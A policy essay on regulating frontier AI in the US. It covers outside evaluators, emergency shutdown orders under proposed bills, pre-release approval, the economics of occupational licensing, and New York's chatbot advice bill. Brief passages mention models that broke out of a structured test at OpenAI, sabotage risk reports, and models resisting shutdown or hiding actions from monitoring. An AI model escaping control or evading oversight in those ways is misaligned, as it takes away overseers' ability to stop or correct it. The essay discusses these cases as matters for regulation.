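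Qualified reviewers are also scarce. In 2026, METR ran the four-company pilot, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, joined the Hugging Face assessment, and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including one on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written with a shortage in mind. The duty to retain an IVO would not begin until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so if nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. King hopes that former AI engineers and insurance veterans will start new firms, though the engineers might first have to sell their shares in their old employers.

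Even a well-staffed reviewer depends on employees who will speak frankly. Whether employees can do so became a public issue at OpenAI in October. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

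The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A company has good reasons to control who sends out sensitive information, even to a trusted evaluator, but employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may tell evaluators less. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to a developer's personnel but would also let the developer impose confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. It doesn't specify what an employee may volunteer. California's special whistleblower protections cover disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company, but not to outside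 evaluators. Congress could protect employees who give honest information to a licensed reviewer through a secure channel.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week. In an essay quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. Zvi agrees that determined companies can game any set of rules, but he wants laws as well.

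### Testing by the government

The government could avoid some of these conflicts by testing models itself. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already develops tests for advanced models and compares American systems with foreign ones. King notes that it has no power to regulate. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that these agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public or include every frontier developer. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI, in the Department of Commerce.

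President Trump expanded voluntary testing on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities by the start of August. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

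The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order to require one, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the test is any good. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological virus might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The access period is also tied to a planned release. The prototype in the Hugging Face breach had no release date, so OpenAI could have taken part in the scheme without ever showing the prototype to the government.

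Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took a much less voluntary approach and directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Anthropic took both models offline entirely, and Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

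The government published neither the directive nor its reasons. The legal basis was probably a 2018 export-control law that lets the Department of Commerce privately tell a company it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to get around the models' safeguards, but that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

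The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

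The government had a voluntary testing scheme on paper, but within two weeks it issued a secret order that took a model away from everyone, including people who used it for ordinary work. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives. People who distrust regulators therefore have a reason to want a law on emergency orders, since it could require officials to explain their orders and let companies challenge them.

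### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. To issue a provisional order, the Secretary would need only a preliminary determination, but would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time.

The laboratory has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision. If the laboratory applies on the last day, it may not get an answer until 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days.

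To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order issued on 14 April would last 90 days, until 13 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point. The laboratory could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

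Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the laboratory could lose six weeks of business without any judge considering whether the evidence justified the order. The Secretary couldn't issue the same order again, because a second provisional order needs materially different facts.

The bill's definition of "imminent" may also be too loose. It covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A Secretary could argue that such a risk is "present" even if the disaster might be years away. Others worry about making intervention too hard. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic shared its own variation on the bill with Congress, and that Nathan Calvin complained it seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a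 model.

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have stopped the June directive, since officials could have cited a different national security concern. But an order under the bill would be much less secret, because Congress would receive every order within three days and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions.

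An order could also apply only to particular users or purposes. The Secretary could stop a model from helping with virus design but still let it answer questions about rashes, if the developer could reliably separate the two. This would suit people who want to limit extreme risks without taking away everyday uses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Covered companies would also have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their systems. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that this would help the industry because customers will trust systems that someone can stop.

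| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable with a new finding | None stated |
| First appeal | Hearing if requested within 10 days; decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days, and silence means refusal |
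| Burden of proof at that stage | On the Secretary | Not stated |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The AI Kill Switch Act offers faster access to a court, but its orders could last indefinitely. It also applies only after an incident. Some incidents, such as a model resisting a shutdown or hiding its actions from monitoring, can occur before anyone is hurt. But a model helping someone make a virus would probably not count as an incident until at least ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. The FRONTIER Act's power to act on a risk is much more useful for engineered pathogens.

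The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the Hugging Face breach even if OpenAI's models had done far more damage. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models broke out during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the models left OpenAI's controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing inside such an environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exclusion still applied.

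The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so its drafters were probably thinking of exercises that stay in the laboratory. They could fix the problem by exempting a test only while its effects remain inside the test environment.

The bill's revenue test creates another gap because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, and a model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. Unless a court counted revenue from earlier versions, the bill would exempt every new model until at least the following January.

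The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exception for testing, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could therefore have acted against OpenAI's prototype, but only if the danger met the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI would also have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

### Approval before release

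None of these measures would make a developer wait for permission to release a model. Wisor told Dougherty that the next step after Illinois's law would be for outside evaluators to judge when models are ready for release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider requiring tests before release. That would be a milder change than requiring approval, which would let an official block a release, because a company could still release its model after testing.

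The case for requiring approval before release is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because an emergency order against the developer can't retrieve copies that others have already made. Approval would also help with other models if a single early user could do irreversible harm. An order issued a week after release would then be too late, and a duty to publish test results wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model despite bad results.

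But a release licence would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. To cover such cases, officials would have to approve training or internal testing, which would involve them much more deeply in research. They would also need a standard for approval. If developers had to prove that their models were well aligned, Anthropic's July models might have failed, even though METR thought the risk was probably low. But approval could give the public too much confidence if officials only had to find no obvious danger.

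Requiring approval would also shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to justify releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to justify stopping one. That could give officials leverage over companies they dislike. Just Security reports speculation that the government targeted Anthropic in June because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Nobody outside government can check this while the reasons are secret, but a licensing agency would have a similar opportunity to target a company whenever it sought approval for a new model.

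Delay would also affect everyday users. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that time, and a 90-day review takes up three quarters. The people waiting might include patients who would get better answers from the new model. A short delay is easy to justify if the review has a good chance of finding a serious danger, but not if it is mostly paperwork.

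Congress could instead make the executive order's 30-day access compulsory, extend it to powerful models that companies use only internally, and leave the government with the burden of proving that a model should be halted. Officials could then act on the dangers that tests can reveal. They would miss other dangers, but so would a licensing agency, unless it refused every model it couldn't vouch for. Refusing all those models would come close to the pause that Sanders and Casar propose.

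## How professional licensing can protect incumbents from competition

A licence to release an AI model would be new, but American states have licensed workers since the nineteenth century. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) reports that the share of the workforce needing a licence rose from about 5% in the 1950s to roughly 25% by the early 2000s. Licences keep out people who would do the work well for less money, as well as people who would do it badly. Critics of consumer AI rules suspect that professions now want to be protected from software in the same way.

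### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Suppose a state has 5 million residents and 5,000 members of some profession, and a rule against outsiders raises the average resident's bills by $10 a year, costing the public $50 million. If all of that goes to the profession, each member gains an average of $10,000 a year, which is enough to justify paying association dues and traveling to the state capital to lobby for the rule. Most residents will never hear of the rule, and one who made the same trip to oppose it would lose a day's pay to save $10 a year.

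In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) argues that states license barbers because people focus far more on the one thing they sell than on any of the thousands of things they buy. He observed that the pressure for a licence came from members of the occupation, and hardly ever from customers they had cheated. He also cited the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that three quarters of licensing boards consisted entirely of practitioners.

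Friedman chose medicine as his main example because he thought it the strongest case for licensing. In almost every state, only graduates of schools approved by a council of the American Medical Association could become doctors. During the Depression, the council wrote to the schools, saying they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. This suggests that the council's power over schools helped limit the number of new doctors, although schools may have had other reasons to admit fewer students in the 1930s.

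Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, extended the argument to industry in general, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Economists call this regulatory capture. Stigler reasoned that an established industry would usually prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it, and that the industry would also try to hold back substitutes. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Critics see something similar in laws that would require a human operator in a self-driving truck.

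Stigler expected large and urban occupations to win licences earlier, but he admitted that his statistics were weak, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, by Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, provides a better test by recording when states began to license hundreds of occupations between 1870 and 2020. Occupations whose work could plausibly hurt customers were licensed earlier and in more places, which fits the view that licensing protects the public. But the founding of a professional association also made licensing much more likely immediately afterwards, and so did a wave of immigrants into the occupation. Safety alone doesn't easily explain the immigration result, since extra competitors don't make the work more dangerous, though legislators may have believed that the newcomers were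 less skilled.

### Customers who can't judge quality

The opposing theory assumes that customers can't tell good work from bad. Suppose half the healers in a town do work worth $100 to a patient and half do work worth $20. Patients will then pay at most the average, $60. If good work costs $70 to provide, the good healers leave and only the bad ones remain. A licence that shuts out the bad healers lets the good ones charge enough to stay.

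George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars, and named licensing as one of the institutions that counteract it. In 1979 Hayne Leland worked out when a minimum standard makes customers better off, but he thought a profession that set its own standard would be more likely to set it too high than too low.

Friedman's answer was certification, in which the government tests healers and certifies the good ones but leaves patients free to use the others. In the example this works as well as a licence, because patients would pay up to $100 for a certified healer. It also limits what certified healers can charge, since patients who think the price is too high can go elsewhere. The argument for licensing that he took most seriously was that incompetence can harm third parties, as when a bad doctor lets an epidemic spread. People who want separate rules for extreme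 risks rely on much the same distinction between customers and bystanders.

Certification depends on customers noticing the certificate and being able to act on it. An unconscious patient can't do either, and someone else usually chooses for a child.

### Wages, prices and quality

Hartley and Kleiner estimate that, across 44 countries, licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. Some of that gap may reflect ability that their surveys don't measure.

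Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. It also made customers willing to pay more, enough to offset 80% of the rise in prices. So if a licence adds $10 to a bill, customers get about $8 of extra value, a better result than Friedman would have expected. Licensing still caused an overall loss, equal to 12% of the total benefit to workers and customers from the occupation. Workers bore 70% of the loss, because higher wages didn't make up for the cost of qualifying. That need not contradict the guild theory, since existing licence holders don't have to qualify again. The study provides little evidence about surgeons, because every state licenses them.

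The supply of doctors in the United States has been tight. Gottlieb and Nicholson (2026) report in *Physician Competition* that the population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. The country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.8. Committees made up mainly of physicians decide how many trainees each specialty may take. But the tight supply is also partly due to a bad forecast. In 1981 a government advisory committee predicted a surplus of 145,000 physicians by 2000, and Congress responded by ending subsidies to medical schools.

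Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training, are the closest existing parallel to a chatbot as a cheaper substitute for a doctor. They earn about $129,000 a year, less than half of what primary care physicians earn. Since 1984, 27 states have let them diagnose, treat and prescribe independently. A 2016 study by Kleiner and colleagues found that looser rules had no effect on mortality or malpractice suits, according to the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of research on licensing and quality. This is good evidence for letting one trained and licensed profession do more of another's work, but much weaker evidence for letting a chatbot do it, since a chatbot lacks that training and has no licence that could be revoked.

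Competition also had a downside. In *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, Currie, Li and Schnell found that when states let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs without a doctor's oversight, general practitioners began to prescribe more opioids and anti-anxiety drugs. The doctors also prescribed the two together more often, against medical guidelines. They may have feared losing patients and given them what they asked for. A company whose chatbot competes for users could face the same temptation.

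There is less research on quality in other occupations than on wages. The Institute for Justice's *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* concludes that licensing mostly does little for quality or safety. The institute campaigns against licensing, but its table includes a favourable result on complaints about real estate brokers, alongside findings of no effect for dentists and teachers.

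*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compared licensed with unlicensed drivers around New York City and New Jersey, and again in Houston after deregulation. The comparison was unusually clean because the app sends a nearby driver and passengers don't choose. The study found no consistent evidence that licensing improved passengers' experience. Houston's new drivers differed from the licensed ones in age and experience, but their ratings and driving looked the same.

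### The teeth-whitening case

Courts can restrain some protectionism, as the Supreme Court did in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. State law didn't specify whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. After dentists complained that other people were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop, often with a warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the non-dentists left the market.

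The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, brought a case against North Carolina's dental board. The FTC alleged that the board was worried about low prices, not safety, according to Epstein Becker Green's *No State Action Antitrust Immunity for North Carolina Dental Board*. The board replied that it was a state agency and that antitrust law doesn't apply to a state's own acts.

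The Court rejected that defence by six votes to three. If active members of an occupation control its board, the board is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision, have power to veto or change it, and not work in the market. Having the power to supervise isn't enough if nobody uses it. The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position may confuse their own interests with the state's, though it didn't accuse the dentists of bad faith.

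The ruling applies to boards, not legislatures. States may still pass laws that reduce competition, as the lawyer Eric Fraser notes in *No antitrust immunity for professional licensing boards*. New York's S7263 and the Illinois therapy law would therefore be safe from this kind of challenge. But a medical board that decided on its own that an old statute covers chatbots, and then sent letters to AI companies, would be in much the same position as the dentists.

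### Telling public protection from guild protection

Since the courts won't review most laws for protectionism, voters and legislators have to judge for themselves whether a law protects incumbents. They can consider the stated motive, who lobbied, the evidence of harm, what people would otherwise use, and whether a milder rule would do.

Officials sometimes say openly that a law is meant to protect jobs. Rinehart points out that when the governor of Illinois signed the therapy law, he said it protected patients and also the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. Officials usually cite only safety, so their not mentioning jobs is weak evidence that protecting jobs wasn't a motive.

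Lobbying records are more informative, but they can mislead too. The economist Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), recalls the alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers" behind limits on alcohol. Baptists supported the limits for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. The moral case for a rule can be right even when some of its supporters profit from it. Doctors may be the first to see what bad advice does to patients, and they also lose income when patients stop coming.

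Opponents of the licensed professions have lobbyists too. Stigler thought an occupation that served everyone would meet no organized opposition, and Gottlieb and Nicholson believe this described physicians before 1980. Since then, large insurers have gained the means and the motive to resist high fees. AI companies are now another rich opponent of the professions, and they have an obvious interest in describing every safety rule as a way to protect incumbents from competition.

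Evidence of harm therefore deserves more weight than anyone's motives. One terrible case shows that a harm is possible, but legislators also need to know how often it happens and whether licensed humans cause it less often. In the dental case, a real safety problem would have shown up as injured customers, but the complaints that prompted the board to act were about prices.

### A thousand patients

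The fourth question, what people would otherwise use, is the easiest to forget. Many people with a symptom don't see a doctor, or can't see one soon. According to Gottlieb and Nicholson, the average wait for an appointment in 15 large American cities is 31 days.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 400 see a doctor, who is right 95% of the time, and the other 600 judge for themselves and are right half the time. That makes 380 plus 300, or 680 right answers. If the 600 use a tool that is right 80% of the time, the total rises to 860. But if the tool is no better than judging alone and 200 patients leave their doctors for it, the total falls from 680 to 590.

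| Invented example | Right with a doctor | Right without one | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 380 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 680 |
| Tool is right 80% of the time | 380 of 400 | 480 of 600 | 860 |
| Tool is right 50% of the time, and 200 patients leave their doctors | 190 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 590 |

In the second case, the tool is worse than a doctor, but 180 fewer people would get a right answer if it were banned. A legislator who compares the tool only with a doctor would miss this. In the third case, a ban would lead to 90 more right answers.

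The result depends on how accurate the tool is and how many patients switch. If 200 leave their doctors, the tool breaks even when it is right about 61% of the time, because 190 plus 61.25% of 800 is 680. If all 400 leave, it must be right 68% of the time to break even. So a tool can be far less accurate than a doctor and still help on balance, as long as it is clearly better than guessing.

The arithmetic treats all mistakes alike, which is a serious simplification. A tool that is excellent on rashes but poor on chest pain could increase both the number of right answers and the number of deaths. The patients who switch may also be the ones who most need a doctor.

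### Milder rules

Milton Friedman distinguished registration, which only puts a person's name on a list, from certification, which tells the public who has passed a test, and licensing, which forbids anyone without a license to practice the occupation. Legislators can rank rules for consumer AI in a similar way, from least to most restrictive, and one question is whether a less restrictive rule would deal with the harm.

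Disclosure is the mildest option. A company would have to tell users that they are talking to software, and perhaps how often it was right in tests. In the third case above, an honest accuracy figure might persuade the 200 patients to stay with their doctors, which would bring the total to 680, the same as under a ban. With the better tool, the total would stay at 860 under disclosure. But disclosure works only if people read the figure and believe it, and long experience with small print suggests that many won't.

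A ban on impersonation goes a little further by stopping a chatbot's maker from presenting it as a licensed doctor or inventing a licence number. But it doesn't help a user who knows the adviser is software and still trusts it too much.

Under certification, a public body or a private laboratory would test tools and let those that pass carry a mark. Tools without the mark could still be sold. Certification suits harms that customers would avoid if they knew about them. But Friedman warned that members of an occupation tend to push for stricter rules, from registration to certification and then to licensing.

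A supervised trial is useful when nobody knows how good a tool is. A state could let a company offer a symptom checker to 5,000 people for six months and have independent doctors check a random 500 of its answers. If 400 were right, the tool's accuracy would be about 80%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, which is well above either break-even point in the example. The state would learn little about rare disasters from 500 answers, so it would also need reports of injuries. It would have to choose reviewers carefully, because doctors may be too strict with a tool that competes with them, or too lenient if the company pays them.

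Prohibition makes sense when these rules fail or when the first mistake would probably be grave. A legislature that starts with prohibition never finds out whether it was necessary. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who wrote a book on licensing boards, argues in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that boards adapt slowly to technology and so limit the public's access to valuable services.

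### Could frontier rules protect incumbents too?

People who suspect dentists of protecting their income should also be willing to suspect OpenAI, because the stronger rules it requested in California could burden newer rivals more than OpenAI itself. The company may also have made the request because of what it learned from the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders cannot be sure which motive mattered more.

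The history of regulation is some reason to worry less about frontier laws than about licences. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman accepts that regulatory capture explains trucking rules and occupational licensing, but finds that it fits the later growth of health, safety and environmental regulation less well. Today's frontier laws belong mostly to the second group. They don't fix prices or limit the number of developers, so they are closer to Friedman's registration. Requiring approval before release would be a true licence, and established companies would gain if officials were slow to approve a newcomer's model.

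Thresholds reverse the guild pattern, because established companies carry the heavy duties and most newcomers don't. This fits Stigler's observation that politics often favours small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

A threshold protects newcomers only as long as it isn't lowered. Friedman's warning about mild rules is therefore a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's ban on officials lowering its thresholds, though Congress could still lower them.

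Revenue thresholds would not protect new companies from a licensing rule that applies to individuals. Chinmayi Sharma, a legal scholar, proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. The engineers would help set their own standards and discipline one another, as doctors do. She argues that customers can't judge AI, and that even the harshest critics of professional licensing accept it for services that customers can't judge. She also acknowledges the risk of anticompetitive practices and suggests safeguards. But the obvious people to staff a licensing board work for the leading developers, and the founders of a rival company would need the board's permission to start. If a state created the board, it would need to supervise it actively, which North Carolina did not do with its dental board.

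## Medical and legal advice from chatbots

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would have made software subject to the licensing laws of more than a dozen professions, including medicine, nursing, engineering and law. Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, described it as a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, but the text she introduced in April 2025 was much broader. She narrowed it in May 2026, and the legislature adjourned the next month, apparently without a floor vote on the bill.

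### What the original bill would have banned

The main clause of the original text, published by the New York State Senate, would have stopped a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would break the licensing laws if an unlicensed person gave it. New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease, pain, injury or physical condition. A chatbot that lists the usual symptoms of appendicitis does no more than an encyclopedia. If a user writes that she has a fever and pain low on her right side, and the chatbot replies that she probably has appendicitis, its answer looks much more like diagnosis.

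Many real questions fall between those two. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a law firm's guide to the bill, drawing the line would be very complex and depend on the facts of each conversation. The first Assembly draft, in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), added a flat ban on "any medical or psychological advice", which would have covered telling someone with a hangover to drink water.

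Courts have faced similar questions about books and older software. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, because he was advising the public in general and had no relationship with any particular reader. Anyone can consult a chatbot too, but unlike the book, it fits its answer to the user's case, so both sides in a dispute over chatbot advice could cite the decision.

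In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and other legal forms, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly warns users it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ruling.

Under S7263, by contrast, a proprietor could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine. This follows from licensing law, which protects patients whether or not they agreed to the risk, so an unlicensed surgeon can't defend himself by showing that his patients knew he had no licence. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* objected that this would punish honest companies. A proprietor would be liable for what its chatbot told people about their health even if the chatbot disclosed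 that it was AI, denied being a doctor and never claimed a credential.

A proprietor was anyone who owned, operated or deployed a chatbot, including a government body, so a court that offered the public a self-help chatbot could have been liable too. Oliver Roberts, a law professor writing for Bloomberg Government, complained that the exemption for developers who only license their models put the burden on the business that serves the user, even though the developer often controls the model's training and safety measures. The criticism is fair, though a clinic could still limit the topics its chatbot discusses and insist on a contract in which the developer shares the cost of lawsuits.

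### Private lawsuits

The New York bill would have let anyone harmed sue a chatbot's proprietor for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was willful. Yolin (2026) explained in *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that Holland & Knight regarded this right to sue as the real departure from New York's usual approach, since regulators would no longer have been the main gatekeepers.

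Suppose a chatbot answers a million legal questions a year and gets 99% of them right. Each right answer is worth $50 to the user, and each wrong one costs the user $2,000. Users gain $49.5 million from the right answers and lose $20 million from the wrong ones, for a net gain of $29.5 million. The company earns ten cents an answer, or $100,000. If even one in a hundred of the injured users sues and wins, the company owes $200,000 and has good reason to stop answering legal questions.

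It could instead charge $20 an answer, which would cover all the losses and still be less than a correct answer is worth. But the people who most need free advice would be the first to stop using the service.

Human lawyers generally owe damages only if they were careless. Roberts points out that S7263 didn't define what it meant to "permit" a response, so a court might have held a company liable for every wrong answer or only for those it should have prevented. Liability for every wrong answer would have been a stricter standard than malpractice law sets for lawyers.

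### The bill after March 2026

The Senate's technology committee approved the bill unanimously in late February, and it advanced to its final reading on 4 March. Two days later, Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, wrote that people could still get general information and advice, provided the chatbot didn't present itself as a licensed professional. The bill's text was not limited to chatbots that present themselves that way. According to its supporting memo, which Yolin quotes, the aim was to ensure that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals".

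On 26 May, Gonzalez amended the bill to match her description of it. It would now forbid operators only from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional. The attorney general would enforce the bill, which no longer allows private lawsuits. The New York State Senate has published both the amended bill and the Assembly's version, which is similar but stricter on operators.

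| | Original S7263 | Amended S7263-A | Assembly's A6545-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must not allow | Any substantive answer that would be unlicensed practice by a human | Impersonation of a licensed professional, if the company knows of it | Impersonation of a licensed professional |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages, plus legal fees if willful | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $15,000 a day |
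| Is disclosing that it is AI a defence? | No | No | No |
| Exception if a user defeats the safeguards | No | Yes | No |

The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no floor vote. The legislature adjourned that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. The Assembly's version had also reached its final reading, but the two houses would have needed to agree on one text. The two-year session runs through the end of 2026, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill in January 2027.

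A case in Pennsylvania shows why the differences between the two texts matter. On 1 May, the state and its medical board sued the company behind Character.AI over "Emilie", a user-created character. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Emilie's description on the platform read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the lawsuit, an investigator told the chatbot about feeling sad and empty, and it offered to book an assessment. It allegedly claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Dechert notes that users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,000 times by mid-April.

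The amended Senate bill contains an exception that the company might have been able to use. If its terms of service forbade characters that pose as doctors, it could have argued that Emilie's creator deliberately got around them, even though the people at risk were other users who had done nothing wrong. The Assembly's version has no such exception. A better exception would apply only when the person who received the advice was the one who defeated the safeguards.

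### A veto of a much milder rule

In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI platforms only to display a notice that their output "may be inaccurate". According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced the bill after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously.

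Hochul called the bill an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have covered art and fiction that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought this might violate free-speech protections. Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology firms had lobbied against it. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise with her next year.

Her objection is reasonable for a program that writes short stories, but a bill limited to health and legal questions would have avoided most of it. The larger problem is that the warning would have done little, because ChatGPT already displays one and a notice beside every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

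### Was S7263 protectionist?

Reason quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who called the original bill "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Applying the five questions from the licensing discussion leads to a more mixed assessment.

Gonzalez had described the package of AI bills that included S7263 as addressing an "urgent need to protect the workforce" from companies' use of AI. Senator Michelle Hinchey, a co-sponsor, has warned that AI could eliminate entire job sectors. Both senators were talking about workers in general, not lawyers or doctors in particular. The memo's aim of reserving professional advice for humans is probably better evidence of motive, because it would exclude software no matter how good it became.

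The lobbying fits the guild theory less well than critics might expect. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) was written by a committee, which speaks only for itself unless the association's House of Delegates adopts its opinion. The committee backed the bill but had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once. It wanted legislators to start where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and it feared the bill would discourage legitimate uses of AI. Lawyers who mainly wanted to shut out a competitor would be unlikely to ask for that. But the committee also wanted a broader definition of "chatbot", so not all of its advice would have narrowed the bill.

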